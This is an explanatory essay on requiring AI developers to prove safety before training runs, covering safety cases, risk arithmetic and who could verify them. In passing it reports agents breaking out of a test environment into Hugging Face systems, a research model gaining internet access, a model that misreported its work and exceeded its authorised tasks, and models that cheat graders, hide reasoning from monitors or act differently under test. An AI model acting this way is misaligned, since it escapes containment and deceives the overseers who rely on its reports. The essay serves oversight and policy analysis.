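# Requiring proof of safety before research: who could check it, and whether the rule can reach privately funded work

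## What does it mean to put the burden of proof on the researcher?

Some research can harm outsiders while it is still under way. A virus altered in a laboratory can infect a technician and spread. A company training a new artificial intelligence (AI) model can lose control of it, or have it stolen, months before any customer sees it. One proposed response is to forbid such work until the researchers have shown that it is safe enough, which in legal terms puts the burden of proof on them. Since 2023, writers on AI policy have argued over whether to apply such a rule to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The argument often goes wrong because "burden of proof" can mean several things.

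### Who brings evidence, how much, and who loses a tie

The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. It is separate from the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be.

The burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, who had worked in coal mines for 31 years, lost his disability award this way in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). He had claimed benefits for black lung disease, and a Labor Department judge found the two sides' evidence equally good and ruled for him because the department let claimants win ties. The Supreme Court rejected that practice. A federal statute puts the burden of proof on whoever asks for an order, and the Court read the phrase to mean a burden of persuasion, under which the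 party that carries the burden loses a tie. A burden of production is much lighter and requires a party only to come forward with some evidence.

The standard of proof, which is how convincing the proof must be, is separate from the question of who carries the burden. American civil courts mostly require that a claim be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* calls the line between burden and standard blurry, since whoever carries the burden has to convince the court to some required level of confidence.

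Suppose a reviewer puts the probability that a planned experiment is unacceptably dangerous at *q*, and the standard of proof is 95 per cent confidence. If officials carry the burden, they can stop the experiment only when *q* is at least 0.95. If the researcher carries it, the experiment can start only when *q* is 0.05 or lower. Between those two numbers, the outcome depends entirely on who carries the burden. If the standard is lowered to "more likely than not", the burden decides the outcome only when *q* is exactly 0.5. So the stricter the standard, the more it matters who carries the burden, and it matters most in fields where little is known yet.

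### One training run under four rules

Imagine a company that wants to train a model with ten times the computing power of its last one. In the company's own tests, the old model gave slight help to someone trying to design a pathogen. Some outside biologists expect the new one to be of real use to an amateur and others doubt it. No test on the old model can settle the question. Whether the run goes ahead depends on the legal rule:

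| Rule | If evidence shows danger | If evidence is inconclusive | If evidence shows safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | Run starts; company may pay later | Run starts; company may pay later | Run starts |
| Disclosure only | Run starts; public learns of the danger | Run starts; public learns of the doubt | Run starts |
| Government power to stop | Officials stop the run | Run starts | Run starts |
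| Licence | Authority refuses | Authority refuses | Run starts |

The biologists' disagreement puts the company in the middle column, where only the licence holds the run back.

Under a liability rule, the company does not have to show anyone anything in advance. If somebody later uses the model to start an outbreak, the victims have to sue, and in an ordinary suit they carry the burden of proof. The prospect of a lawsuit does have some effect on research beforehand. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on AI and culpability, treats brittle safeguards, human oversight and the choice of training constraints as evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care, which gives a prudent company a reason to get them right first. But liability is a weak protection against a large enough catastrophe, because nobody can pay for the harm afterwards. Liability insurance, bonds and compensation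 funds all assume that someone can, as Common Dreams' opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out.

A disclosure rule would make the company publish its safety plans and test results. The public would learn that the biologists disagree, but the run would still start on schedule. Companies can also publish little of substance. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' published safety policies, one developer accepted in its policy that safeguards must be proven effective before deployment but included no such proof. The policy scored 10 per cent on that item and zero on outside verification.

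A power to stop work puts the burden of proof on the government. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would let officials make companies halt models that pose a risk to human life or the economy, according to UA.News' *Anthropic proposes courts block dangerous AI models*. Under a more limited draft bill from the AI company Anthropic, the Commerce Department would ask a judge to halt a model's release, as UA.News' *Anthropic proposes blocking AI models if more than 50 people risk dying* reports. In the imagined case, experts disagree and no one has established a danger, so officials would probably lose. They would also have to know about the run before it began.

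In United States nuclear licensing, by contrast, *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* places the burden on the applicant in proceedings before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. A company under such a rule could not train its model until it had resolved the biologists' doubts or reduced them to the level the standard allows. The company would therefore have a reason to investigate those doubts. Under the other three rules, it gains little from running an awkward experiment on its old model and might even prefer not to know the result.

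### Safety cases

In several industries, applicants meet the burden of proof with a document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to give approval.

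Safety cases grew out of a run of disasters between the 1960s and the 1980s. Before then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport showed that they were safe by following design rules. After the disasters, critics argued that a company could follow every rule without thinking hard about how its own plant might fail. A company writing a safety case has to do that thinking, because it must argue that the risk is acceptable and can't just report that it ran the standard tests. Nuclear operators, aviation and aerospace firms, defence contractors and makers of self-driving cars now use safety cases.

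A safety case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary AI model:

- The objective is the claim to establish. In their sketch, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in ten million.
- The argument says why the objective holds. Theirs is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, since it falls short of every capability on a list of red lines.
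- The evidence supports the argument, and includes test results and reports from outsiders who have tried to make the model misbehave.
- The scope says when the conclusion applies. The imaginary model is open to anyone with an online account, with automated monitoring, and the developer must write a new case once the model has improved beyond a set margin.

Reviewers of a safety case assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, so the burden of proof is built into the format. It is less clear whether safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they do, though most practitioners think so, and some engineers warn that an impressive document can give false assurance when neither its writers nor its reviewers understand the system well enough.

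The scope of a safety case usually gets too little attention. Google DeepMind has produced a case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against the people supervising it. The case claims that scheming could not lead to severe harm in any of Google's internal uses of the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that customers cannot rely on this conclusion because they get the model without Google's oversight of it. A case limited to internal use is closer to what a rule about research needs. But this one covers an existing model, and the imagined company has yet to train one. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases could also inform the decision to begin a training run, but they work out only the case for deployment.

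### Why the rule covers experiments

Regulators commonly test products such as cars and toys before they go on sale, which is sensible when the buyer is the person at risk. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, argues that powerful AI does not fit this pattern. Even if a company never releases a model, thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and during training or in-house use it may pursue goals nobody intended. METR compares this with work on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security applies long before anyone has a product. Withdrawing a model from the market can end most of the risk from customers, but someone can still steal the trained model even if all further work stops.

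In January 2025 this was mostly a forecast, but in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To measure how good its models were at hacking, OpenAI (2026) had left off safeguards that it applies to its public products. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype, which led the effort and, by OpenAI's account, "was never intended for public release". A law requiring proof of safety before release would never have applied to the prototype.

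Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on the 16th. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer, worried about its own data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. For about a week, then, OpenAI had nothing to disclose, and a government with the power to stop the test would not have known it had a reason to.

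Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in a Common Dreams news report, objected to the common use of "rogue" to describe these events. She said the system had a faulty reward function and was doing a task that people had set it, with access that people had given it. This is a serious dispute about what AI systems are like, but on either description the harm occurred during an experiment. In the same report, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute drew the practical lesson: "We cannot rely solely on testing models just before commercial release."

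A licence might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI described the test environment as highly isolated, and a reviewer reading that description in June might well have believed it. The incident is good evidence that a safety rule should cover experiments, but much weaker evidence that reviewers would have spotted the problem.

### From a forum post to "affirmative safety"

An early statement of the idea for AI appeared in an April 2023 forum post, *Reframing the burden of proof* (Akash, 2023). Akash saw that when testers looked for dangerous abilities in a model and found none, everyone treated it as safe. He wanted companies to have to show that their models were safe, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires of drug companies before they may sell a medicine. He argued that the possible losses, up to human extinction, were far larger than the gains from having a safe model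 a few years sooner, and that tests might miss dangers, especially in a model with reasons to hide them. He also argued that the companies were better placed to produce the evidence because they had more money, expertise and access than any outside auditor.

One reader thought the FDA was a poor example because it had kept safe and effective medicines off the market, and suggested aviation instead. Another worried that strict rules would hold back responsible companies and let a careless one develop the technology first. In related discussions, a sceptic said the same burden would have stifled a great deal of innovation if it had been applied to every earlier technology. A common reply was that critics should first have to show that a kind of technology can be dangerous, and once they have, makers should have to show that their particular version is safe.

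The post covered existing models, not training runs. A year later, its author, Akash Wasil, and five others went further. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies should have to make their case before developing a high-risk system as well as before deploying one. A regulator would list the kinds of catastrophe it cared about and set a maximum acceptable risk for each. The developer would then have to show that its activities stayed below every limit, not just that there was no clear evidence of danger.

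*Affirmative safety* gives example limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. It does not specify whether 1 in 100,000 means per year, per model or per company, which greatly affects how strict the limit is. By contrast, the paper notes that nuclear regulators require a reactor design to show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. A regulator that sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 must also set a standard of proof, meaning how confident it needs to be that the true risk is lower.

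### Does the demand amount to a ban?

In the sharpest reply to the 2023 post, a commenter argued that the proposal amounted to a ban on AI development. Nobody knew what a proof of safety for an AI model would look like, the commenter wrote, so no company could supply one. If the government softened the rule so that companies could pass, the commenter expected either a six-thousand-page filing that only large firms could afford or proof of some narrow point with little connection to safety. Some supporters' demands fit this reading. Greg Colbourn, commenting on a copy of the post, wanted the company to prove perfect alignment with no failure modes.

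Akash replied that he had asked for evidence strong enough to put safety beyond reasonable doubt, which is different from a ban. Another reader suggested "burden of evidence" as a better name. They are right on the literal point, since the reactor rule allows some quantified risk of core damage, and a safety case is an argument that a system is safe *enough*.

The objection survives in a narrower form. A demand for evidence is still a ban in practice if nobody can produce the evidence, which may be the case for the most capable models. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers could argue that the models of that time were safe by showing they were too weak to cause a catastrophe, but that nobody yet knew how to give reliable assurance for much more dangerous ones. *Affirmative safety* concedes that research into the inner workings of models had not yet produced findings that could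 meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thought a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades. He preferred that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, even if they could not fully justify them at the start. Supporters of a strict rule can accept all of this and still see the lack of evidence that a dangerous experiment is safe enough as a reason to wait.

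How strict the rule is also depends on what happens when a researcher fails to prove safety, which need not be outright refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two cases from 2025 in which companies went ahead but treated doubt as a reason for more caution. OpenAI switched on extra safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking although it lacked "definitive evidence" that they were needed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter tier of its own safety policy because it could not rule out that further testing would show dangerous abilities. A regulator could similarly allow a training run under tighter security and monitoring when the evidence is inconclusive, provided there is reason to think those precautions would work.

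## What would a developer have to show before an AI experiment?

Any reason to trust such precautions would have to come from the developer's safety case. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines on what that case should contain for one kind of experiment, reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines do not cover later use of the model by staff or customers. OpenAI describes the full safety case as an "aspirational north star" that it is still working towards, but the guidelines are specific enough to build an example from.

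### A safety case for one training run

Suppose the company that wanted ten times the computing power now has its larger model and plans six weeks of reinforcement learning to teach it long programming jobs. Its safety case has to open with a claim precise enough to be false, for example that the chance of the model's own actions during the run causing severe harm outside the company is no more than 1 in 100,000. The number is one of the limits in *Affirmative safety*, with "per run" filled in. Anthropic, which published sketches of safety cases in 2024, thought that a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, but that a case would ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe, as this one does. The claim covers only the model's own actions, so theft of the model would need a separate security argument.

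Next, the company has to state the scope of its case, which covers this model, a stated list of training tasks, a fixed computing budget and a closed research environment. The case lapses if the company adds a new kind of task, or if the half-trained model does much better on ability tests than the company forecast. The company also has to state what may happen to the model's output. It might use a model in training to write data for other models or to grade them, which could pass on any bad habits. OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace all such uses, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

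The claim has five sub-claims. The first three rows below come from the technical part of OpenAI's guidelines, the fourth from the part on operations, and the last from the part on investigating incidents.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not teach the model to do harm | Reviews of tasks and graders; analysis of earlier runs; behaviour tests during the run | The model behaves well only when it recognises a test |
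| A model that tried to do harm could not reach the outside world | Results of repeated attempts to break the containment | The model becomes more capable than the attackers who tested it |
| Monitors would notice an attempt in time | Share of planted misbehaviour that the monitors catch | The model learns to hide its reasoning |
| Staff would stop the run | Named managers with vetoes; written dissents; timed stop drills | Managers let a run continue because delay is expensive |
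| The company would find the cause of any failure and fix it | Records that nobody can alter; root-cause reports | The company does not count failed attempts as incidents |

For the first sub-claim, the company would check its training tasks by hand and with AI agents, looking for places where training rewards cheating. It would also test the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether a model obeys restrictions, deceives users, misbehaves in realistic office work or fakes good behaviour when it suspects a test. Under the guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further training.

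Good test results can mislead. OpenAI recommends adjusting graders so that they penalise a model for exploiting its test environment. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety, warns that this can backfire because models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean either that the model is honest or that it cheats more subtly, and the company needs some other kind of evidence to tell which.

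The same difficulty affects monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before acting, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI advises keeping this text away from the automated graders, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to produce it regardless of what it then does.

OpenAI wants the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each to have a veto over a run. Before it starts, staff would write down how they think it could go wrong. The managers responsible would be judged on the safety case in their performance reviews, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. The vetoes all belong to senior managers, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who likes the list of measures as an aspiration, would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff.

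He also wants an attempt at harm to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. If the containment stops forty attempts and the company logs none of them, its records will seem to support the first sub-claim even though those attempts disprove it.

### How the numbers would add up

The company cannot show by direct trial that the risk of disaster is below 1 in 100,000 per training run. If monitors catch all of 300 planted attempts, the result supports a miss rate below about 1 in 100 at 95 per cent confidence, because a monitor that missed 1 in 100 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 300. By the same arithmetic, showing a risk below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 training runs without a disaster.

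So the company has to combine weaker claims by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose it estimates a 1 in 10 chance that the model attempts something seriously harmful, a 1 in 100 chance that an attempt gets past containment, and a 1 in 100 chance that monitors and staff then fail to stop it. The product is 1 in 100,000, just within the limit.

The last factor is the weak point, because a model able to defeat the containment is probably unusually good at evading monitors too. If an escaped model has a 1 in 2 chance of evading them, the product becomes 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times the limit, even though the results of the separate tests are unchanged. A reviewer would learn more by asking what the safeguards have in common than by re-running any single test.

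### What OpenAI now requires of itself

OpenAI's earlier policy, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, required much less before training. A model needed safeguards during development only if it reached "Critical", the company's highest danger level. An internal advisory group made recommendations, which the company's leaders could reject.

The rules OpenAI described on 18 November 2026 start earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (when employees use it for practical work) and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it cannot yet count on the model's good behaviour. It relies more on behaviour as a model gains access to more systems. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these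 decisions. The advisory group "may" also review them, a wording that leaves OpenAI a good deal of discretion.

Three decisions in 2026 show how the company has used its discretion. In August, OpenAI had early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. It stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI ran smaller experiments during the pause to get that evidence. This is close to putting the burden of proof on the researcher, although OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

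IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the September pause came after a research model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September, and that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order. A measured time like that is good evidence for the fourth sub-claim in the example, but it doesn't show whether or how soon someone would decide to give the order.

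On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. It was not among the models affected by the September pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as normal business, since users would not have liked the model.

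OpenAI deserves credit for the cancellation, but it discovered the problem by testing a model it had already trained, which is awkward for anyone who wants proof before training. A safety case written before the run would have relied on the record of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, and the new model turned out worse in the respects that such a case has to predict. So a safety case for a training run needs checkpoints at which the company repeats the tests after a manager has signed the initial document, and a commitment to stop if the results drift from the forecast.

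### The two proposals of 30 November 2026

Two companies have since proposed that others should have to meet requirements of this kind. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a shorter proposal for shared safety standards.

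Amodei would require companies to assess the risks of training a model or using it internally, as well as of releasing it. State agencies or licensed private bodies would carry out mandatory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report published on a Greek technology site. An authority could block training or use when a model's abilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not kept pace. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. The proposal also covers evaluators who work inside the companies.

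OpenAI proposes limits, adjustable over time, on how far AI may surpass people. It also proposes that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, it wants the test to be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved.

OpenAI's wording sets a stricter burden of proof than Amodei's package, because a developer that cannot demonstrate its safeguards does not proceed. Amodei's limits on abilities work in a similar way, but if an authority may block only the models it judges unsafe, inconclusive test results favour the company. His waiting period requires no proof. It gives people 90 days to find out whether the model is safe, and it ends whether or not they have.

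On enforcement, though, Amodei's proposal is stricter than OpenAI's. He is asking for a law that gives a public authority the power to say no. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI's text leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI had said in a separate policy paper in September that the international standards it favoured would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements. If nobody enforces it, a strict burden of proof may hold back less research than a weak one that a regulator enforces.

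Anthropic has adopted a milder version of its own plan. Its voluntary wait is 14 days, which it says it may lengthen, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In Common Dreams (2026), Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but noted that Anthropic had so far promoted only one federal bill, which would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Both complaints are reasonable, but neither shows that the five principles would be bad law if Congress passed them.

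### Perplexity, and why outsiders cannot check it

OpenAI proposes defining its thresholds by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. To score it, a tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that really came next, then averages the results to get the log-perplexity. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, and the average is 0.92. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, here about 2.5, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens.

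OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) a week before the proposal. On OpenAI's main evaluation set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is the best argument for the measure, because tests for particular dangers can only find dangers that somebody has thought of, while a general score can give a developer reason to slow down before anyone knows what the next model will be able to do.

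The scores come from OpenAI's internal code, however, and InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that third parties cannot verify them. Nor can anyone compare them with another company's scores. Developers test on different collections of text and train on different mixtures, as Pachocki acknowledges in the list of drawbacks that Mint's *Explained* reproduces. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a page equally well, each with a total score of 250. If one divides the page into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their average scores per token are 1.0 and 0.83. That gap is twice the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it reflects no difference in ability. Scoring by the character would remove this distortion, and a shared, secret test set would remove another, but someone would have to keep the set secret and run the test.

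A more basic problem is that perplexity describes the base model, which a company trains on vast amounts of text before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki says step-by-step reasoning has made models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. OpenAI hopes to put the base model behind the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra through more reinforcement learning and release a better-behaved successor. The two models would have the same base-model score, even though Astra failed OpenAI's safety tests. The six-week run in the worked example would not change the score either. A regulator could use a perplexity threshold to decide when to demand a safety case for the next base model, but would also need other tests for experiments on an existing one.

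Perplexity may still be a better measure than computing power used in training, which is how laws usually define frontier models. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for slowing development but thought it much better than computing power alone, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing.

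### When the argument itself is wrong

Every number in a safety case depends on the argument that produced it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out what follows from this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on risks with very low probabilities and very high stakes. The true risk has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

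Suppose a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶, to the risk, so the reviewer should put the total at about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. If the developer refines its analysis and lowers its figure to one in a trillion, the reviewer's estimate hardly changes.

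The limit in the worked example was 1 in 100,000. If a serious flaw in the argument would mean a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, the case can meet that limit only if the chance of such a flaw is below 1 in 100. Buhl and colleagues imagined a safety case with a limit of 1 in 10 million, which on the same assumption requires the chance of a serious flaw to be below 1 in 10,000. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident in reasoning about a kind of system that is only a few years old. A more sceptical reviewer might put the chance of a flaw at 1 in 10 and the chance of disaster, if there is one, at 1 in 100, which gives an overall risk of 1 in 1,000.

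Mistakes can enter in several places. The underlying theory may be wrong, for instance the belief that penalties make models honest. The model of the situation may leave something out, such as the link between containment and monitoring that was missing from the multiplication above, or someone may get the sums wrong. Developers also find problems by taking more time. During its six-week delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Many may have been trivial, but a security argument signed in November would have described systems that still contained them.

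Although any argument could be wrong, this reasoning does not rule out all research, because the second part of the formula also depends on how dangerous the work would be if the argument failed. If the safety case for a study of earthworms is flawed, the world is still about as safe as before. The formula makes a difference only where there is independent reason to expect serious harm. In those cases, adding a second argument that rests on different assumptions lowers the risk much more than refining the first. OpenAI's layers of protection are an attempt at this, and they work to the extent that one mistaken belief cannot cause several layers to fail at once.

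### Safety cases written to confirm a conclusion

The chance that an argument is flawed depends partly on why people wrote it. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that had been flying for over thirty years, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that the case had missed the key dangers. Those who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", given its long record, and had treated the work as paperwork to document that. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards on its list open. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the documents "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start by looking for danger.

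An AI developer can likewise assume that its next model is "safe anyway" because earlier models caused no catastrophe, and it has more money at stake than the Nimrod team did. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that particular rules or new laws would not be enough and that the companies' culture had to change. Discussing Amodei's proposal in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he cannot see how to specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game.

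Engineers from the older safety-case tradition have a different complaint, that AI researchers borrowed the name but left out much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that most published work on AI safety cases asks whether a finished model is safe to release, and answers by testing it and finding nothing wrong. An aircraft maker would not rely on test flights alone, because an aircraft's safety depends on engineering decisions made throughout its development. A proper safety case begins when development begins and continues until the system is retired. Their paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warns that a company that writes the case at the end may produce "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

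Feakins and colleagues point to a published sketch of a safety case in which the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results support it. Another paper suggests that a company's organisation and training culture matter to the safety case only for weaker models. Feakins and colleagues think the reverse is more plausible, because the less anyone understands a powerful system, the more its safety depends on the people running it.

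AI researchers can partly answer the critique. Their field is new, and the early papers described their arguments as sketches. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl's team briefly discussed the whole life of a system, and that another early framework mentioned decisions about whether to continue training. OpenAI's guidelines, which came out six months after the critique, partly address it by calling for evidence about data, graders and management before a run starts, but they cover only reinforcement learning. Feakins and colleagues had specifically warned against writing separate cases for separate stages, because a decision made in one stage can create a danger that appears only in another.

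Other critics would abandon safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly made safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk, and that his complaint describes paper safety. They are probably right about good practice, but Greenblatt is worried about what companies will do under pressure, and the Nimrod case came from an industry with decades of practice. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further, arguing that judging models case by case cannot work while scientists cannot reliably determine what a model might do, and that a formal process would let companies continue acting dangerously with official approval.

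This depends partly on whether anyone has the job of attacking the argument. Pachocki wants developers to agree on standards for attacking it before they first use a model. The Nimrod programme had an independent adviser, the defence contractor QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do its job properly.

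## Who could check a safety case?

An adviser that is independent on paper, as QinetiQ was, can still let a bad safety case pass. A verifier is anyone outside the research team who checks the case. How well it does the job depends on who can hire and fire it, what it is allowed to see, how much it knows, whether it can stop the work, and what it loses by being wrong. Companies and policymakers have proposed six candidate verifiers for frontier AI, and each has at least one weakness.

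| Verifier | Independence | Access | Expertise | Power to stop work | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own board | Low | Full, if managers are candid | Mostly borrowed from staff | Immediate | To shareholders |
| Government institute | High from companies, low from politicians | By agreement, unless a law compels it | Good on security threats | None yet in the US | Mostly immune |
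| Ordinary auditor | Developer picks and pays | Set by contract or law | Strong on procedures, weaker on models | None | For careless work |
| Licensed private verifier | Developer picks from a government list | Set by law | Checked at licensing | Can alert the government | Close to none under the FRONTIER Act |
| Evaluator inside the company | Depends on the employer | Continuous | High | Depends on the employer | Depends on the employer |
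| Industry standards body | Low | Whatever members grant | High | Only over willing members | Unsettled |

A company's board can halt a training run the same day. But directors rely on managers for information, and they answer to the owners. In 2021 a Delaware judge let Boeing's shareholders sue its directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors' insurers settled for $237.5 million, which went to Boeing rather than to the passengers' families. A board's legal duty is to protect the company, which only partly overlaps with protecting everyone else.

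A government institute does not need the developer's fees. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, Congress had still not formally authorised it in June 2026, and a draft bill would have given it $100 million a year to evaluate AI systems and write voluntary standards. The Commerce Secretary had already renamed it once, removing the word "safety". Without a firmer basis in law, such an institute still depends on the politicians who oversee it, even though it is independent of the companies.

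Ordinary auditors check whether a company does what it claims. In the worked example of a six-week training run, they could confirm that named managers hold vetoes and that staff have timed their stop drills. They would have more trouble judging whether a clever model could fool the monitors.

Evaluators who work inside the company, as Amodei proposed in November, could watch a run as it happened. The US nuclear regulator similarly stations its own inspectors at power plants, and reassigns them after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Because the government pays these inspectors, they are in a much stronger position than an evaluator paid by the developer would be.

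### The planned Standards Authority

The remaining candidate is a body that the developers would create themselves. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, licenses securities professionals and is funded by its members' fees. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the body's planned name in its title and reports that the companies had first wanted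 federal oversight.

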